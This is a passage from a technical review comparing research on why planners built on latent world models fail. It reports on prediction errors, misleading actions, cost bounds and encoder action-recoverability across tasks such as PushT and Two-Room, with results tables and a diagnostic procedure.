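| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online modeling | After adversarial modeling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Online modeling helped on only one task of three and did not reduce the gap, although it looks like the more direct remedy. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data may not be the cause. Adversarial training reduced the gap and made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, which removed many of the poor solutions where a gradient-based search gets stuck. Part of the fault therefore lay in how the model's predictions varied between nearby actions, which matters most to a planner that follows gradients.

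Online modeling requires a simulator throughout training. Adversarial modeling requires the designer to choose the size of the changes, and large changes can make the agent worse. In return, the gradient-based planner takes about a tenth as long as CEM.

In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) search for slight variations on a recorded action whose predicted results are closer to the recorded outcome than the prediction for the recorded action itself. They find many, but when they execute these actions from the same state, the results are further from the recorded outcome. A planner with that outcome as its goal would therefore prefer the wrong action.

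Their remedy adds a penalty to training:

max(0, average of [E(a) − E(a′)])

E(a) is the prediction error for the recorded action, E(a′) is the error for the altered one, and the average covers a batch of steps. Suppose E(a) and E(a′) are 0.05 and 0.03 for one step, and 0.04 and 0.07 for another. The differences are 0.02 and −0.03, so their average is negative and the penalty is zero. The method therefore discourages misleading actions across the batch but does not remove every one.

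Wang and colleagues added the penalty to two world models and tested them in four simulated environments, two of which also had a stricter version. The success rate rose in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.2 and 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on the stricter version of TwoRoom, from 82.0 to 95.8 per cent. Each figure averages five runs of the planner with one trained model, so chance variation in training could account for the smaller gains.

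Adversarial modeling changes an action and trains the model to predict the same outcome, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in actions. The penalty on misleading actions instead encourages the model to distinguish between nearby actions. Both methods improved planning, but one group mainly tested a gradient-based planner and the other tested CEM, and neither group compared the two methods.

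The groups also report different results from collecting new data. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 5 per cent of the usual data, executed the misleading actions it preferred, and trained it further on the outcomes. On Reacher and a cube-moving task, this helped more than executing the same number of randomly altered actions from the same states. New data can therefore help if it comes from actions that mislead the model. The small starting dataset may also explain why new data helped here when online modeling mostly did not.

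### When the score misjudges the outcome

Even an imperfect prediction can leave the planner's choice unchanged. Lin and Zhao work out how large the error can be. Let ε be the average squared error in the predicted final encoding. Then

|Ĉ − C| ≤ ε + 2√(εC)

Two candidates are sure to keep their order in the predicted costs when the gap between their realized costs is larger than the sum of their error bounds. If candidate A has a realized cost of 0.10 and candidate B has 0.50, A's predicted cost is sure to be lower than B's when their error bounds add up to less than 0.40.

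| ε for both | Bound for A | Bound for B | Sum | Order guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.49 | No |

In the second row, the model could predict 0.27 for A and 0.26 for B, and the planner would choose B.

The bound also grows with distance from the goal. If the realized costs were 1.0 and 1.4, the difference would still be 0.40, but with ε at 0.01 the bounds would add up to 0.46 and the guarantee would fail. This is another reason nearby subgoals make planning easier.

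The guarantee covers only the ranking that perfect predictions would give, and that ranking can be wrong. In a task with two rooms, a position just across the wall from the goal may have an encoding close to the goal's, even though the agent would need a long detour to get from there to the goal.

Lin and Zhao measured both kinds of error by executing 63 candidates for each of 2,048 start-goal pairs. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two costs rank the candidates identically.

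| Task | Model | Predicted and realized | Realized and physical | Predicted and physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | LeWorldModel | 0.894 | 0.908 | 0.854 |
| PushT | CARE-WM | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.910 |
| Two-Room | LeWorldModel | 0.933 | 0.866 | 0.847 |
| Two-Room | CARE-WM | 0.989 | 0.939 | 0.929 |

With perfect predictions, LeWorldModel's agreement with the physical cost would rise from 0.854 to 0.908 on PushT, but only from 0.847 to 0.866 on Two-Room. Most of the disagreement on Two-Room therefore comes from the score. All the models ranked the same candidates, so the test doesn't cover the plans that each model's own search would have ended with. Tian and colleagues found that prediction errors matter much more among those plans, so the table may understate the effect of these errors.

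CARE-WM changes LeWorldModel's training in two ways. It trains the model on its own predictions, and it relaxes a constraint on the spread of the encodings when they already meet it closely enough. The success rate rose from 84 to 97 per cent on PushT, from 84 to 96 per cent on Two-Room, and by 2 to 5 points on three other tasks. Each training update took about 15 per cent longer.

The separate changes show why prediction error is a poor guide to planning. On Two-Room, training on the model's own predictions halved the error and raised success from 84 to 88 per cent. Adding the second change left the error almost the same but raised success to 96 per cent, which suggests that it improved the score. On PushT, a variant that blocked part of the training signal had a lower error than LeWorldModel, but success fell from 84 to 53 per cent. Error is measured in each model's own encoding, so small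 differences in error between models mean little, but a 31-point drop in success is hard to dismiss.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked for a better guide to planning success than prediction error. They froze each trained world model and trained a small network to recover the action from the encodings of two consecutive real images. If the network succeeds, the encoder distinguishes the effects of different actions. Across many models for a cube-moving task, how well the network recovered the action had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for prediction error. This measure uses no predictions, so the result suggests that the encoder, on which the score also depends, contributes to planning failures.

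Recovering actions from *predicted* states was less informative. A world model receives the action as an input, so its prediction can encode the action without showing the action's real effect. When Chen and colleagues trained models to make actions recoverable from predictions, a network that could read those actions often failed on real images. On the cube task, this training raised success from 74 to 78 per cent, while the same training on real images raised it to 84 per cent. On the two simpler tasks, both versions helped by similar amounts. The round-trip check also reads actions from predicted states, so if its network had learned only from predictions, it could approve a prediction that merely repeats the planned action.

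*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a score can fail even when prediction is perfect. If the encoder gives two outcomes the same encoding, the model can predict that encoding exactly, but no distance between encodings will separate the outcomes. In the sword-and-shield example, suppose the encoder records the agent's square but not what it carries or what lies on the ground. When the agent steps to the side of the sword's old square, its new state has the same encoding as the closed-off state. The predicted and realized costs are both zero, although the agent hasn't reached the target and never can.

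Their remedy also trains the encoder to keep actions recoverable. If it merges the outcomes of two actions a₁ and a₂ taken from the same state, the average squared error in recovering the action is at least

p(1 − p) · ‖a₁ − a₂‖² / d

where p is how often the first action occurs and d is the number of values in an action. For two equally common actions of −1 and 1, the best guess is 0 and the error is 1, so training pushes the encoder to separate the outcomes.

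Shi and colleagues tested this on Push-T with the same recorded movements shown in 24 visual styles. With the same planner, success rose from 9.1 to 77.2 per cent over three training runs. With a single style, it rose from 72.2 to 87.5 per cent. But this training would not fix the encoder in the sword-and-shield example. Each move leads to a different square, so the square alone reveals the action, and the encoder could keep ignoring the sword and shield without penalty.

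### Where the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Fault it tests for | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert subgoals in *PILOT* | Proposals | Better timing and sharper images |
| Model-simulator gap of Agrawal and colleagues | Predictions | Little else, but only one maze |
| Misleading actions of Wang and colleagues | Predictions | Errors in the encoder, since the test skips the realized cost |
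| Three costs of Lin and Zhao | Predictions and scores separately | Little else, but only on shared candidates |
| Recovered actions of Chen and colleagues | The encoder behind the score | Other differences between the models |
| Action training of Shi and colleagues | The encoder behind the score | Easier prediction with the new encodings |

The disagreement is clearest on Push-T, which all six groups used. Expert subgoals added 30 points on the longer tasks, adversarial modeling added 16, CARE-WM added 13, and keeping actions recoverable added 15 with a single visual style. Each group found gains in the part it set out to repair. Differences in task length explain some of this. The long tasks in *PILOT* took an expert at least 130 steps, whereas Lin and Zhao allowed 50 steps per attempt, so subgoals could help more in *PILOT*. The groups also used different world models and planners, and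 none repaired all three parts in one agent to see which gains overlap.

A designer with a simulator can still locate the fault in a particular agent by executing the plans that the agent's own search returns for each subgoal. If the predicted and realized costs disagree, the fault is in the world model. If they agree with each other but not with the physical cost, the fault is in the encoder or the distance measure. If all three costs are low at every subgoal and the agent still fails the task, the fault is in the subgoals.
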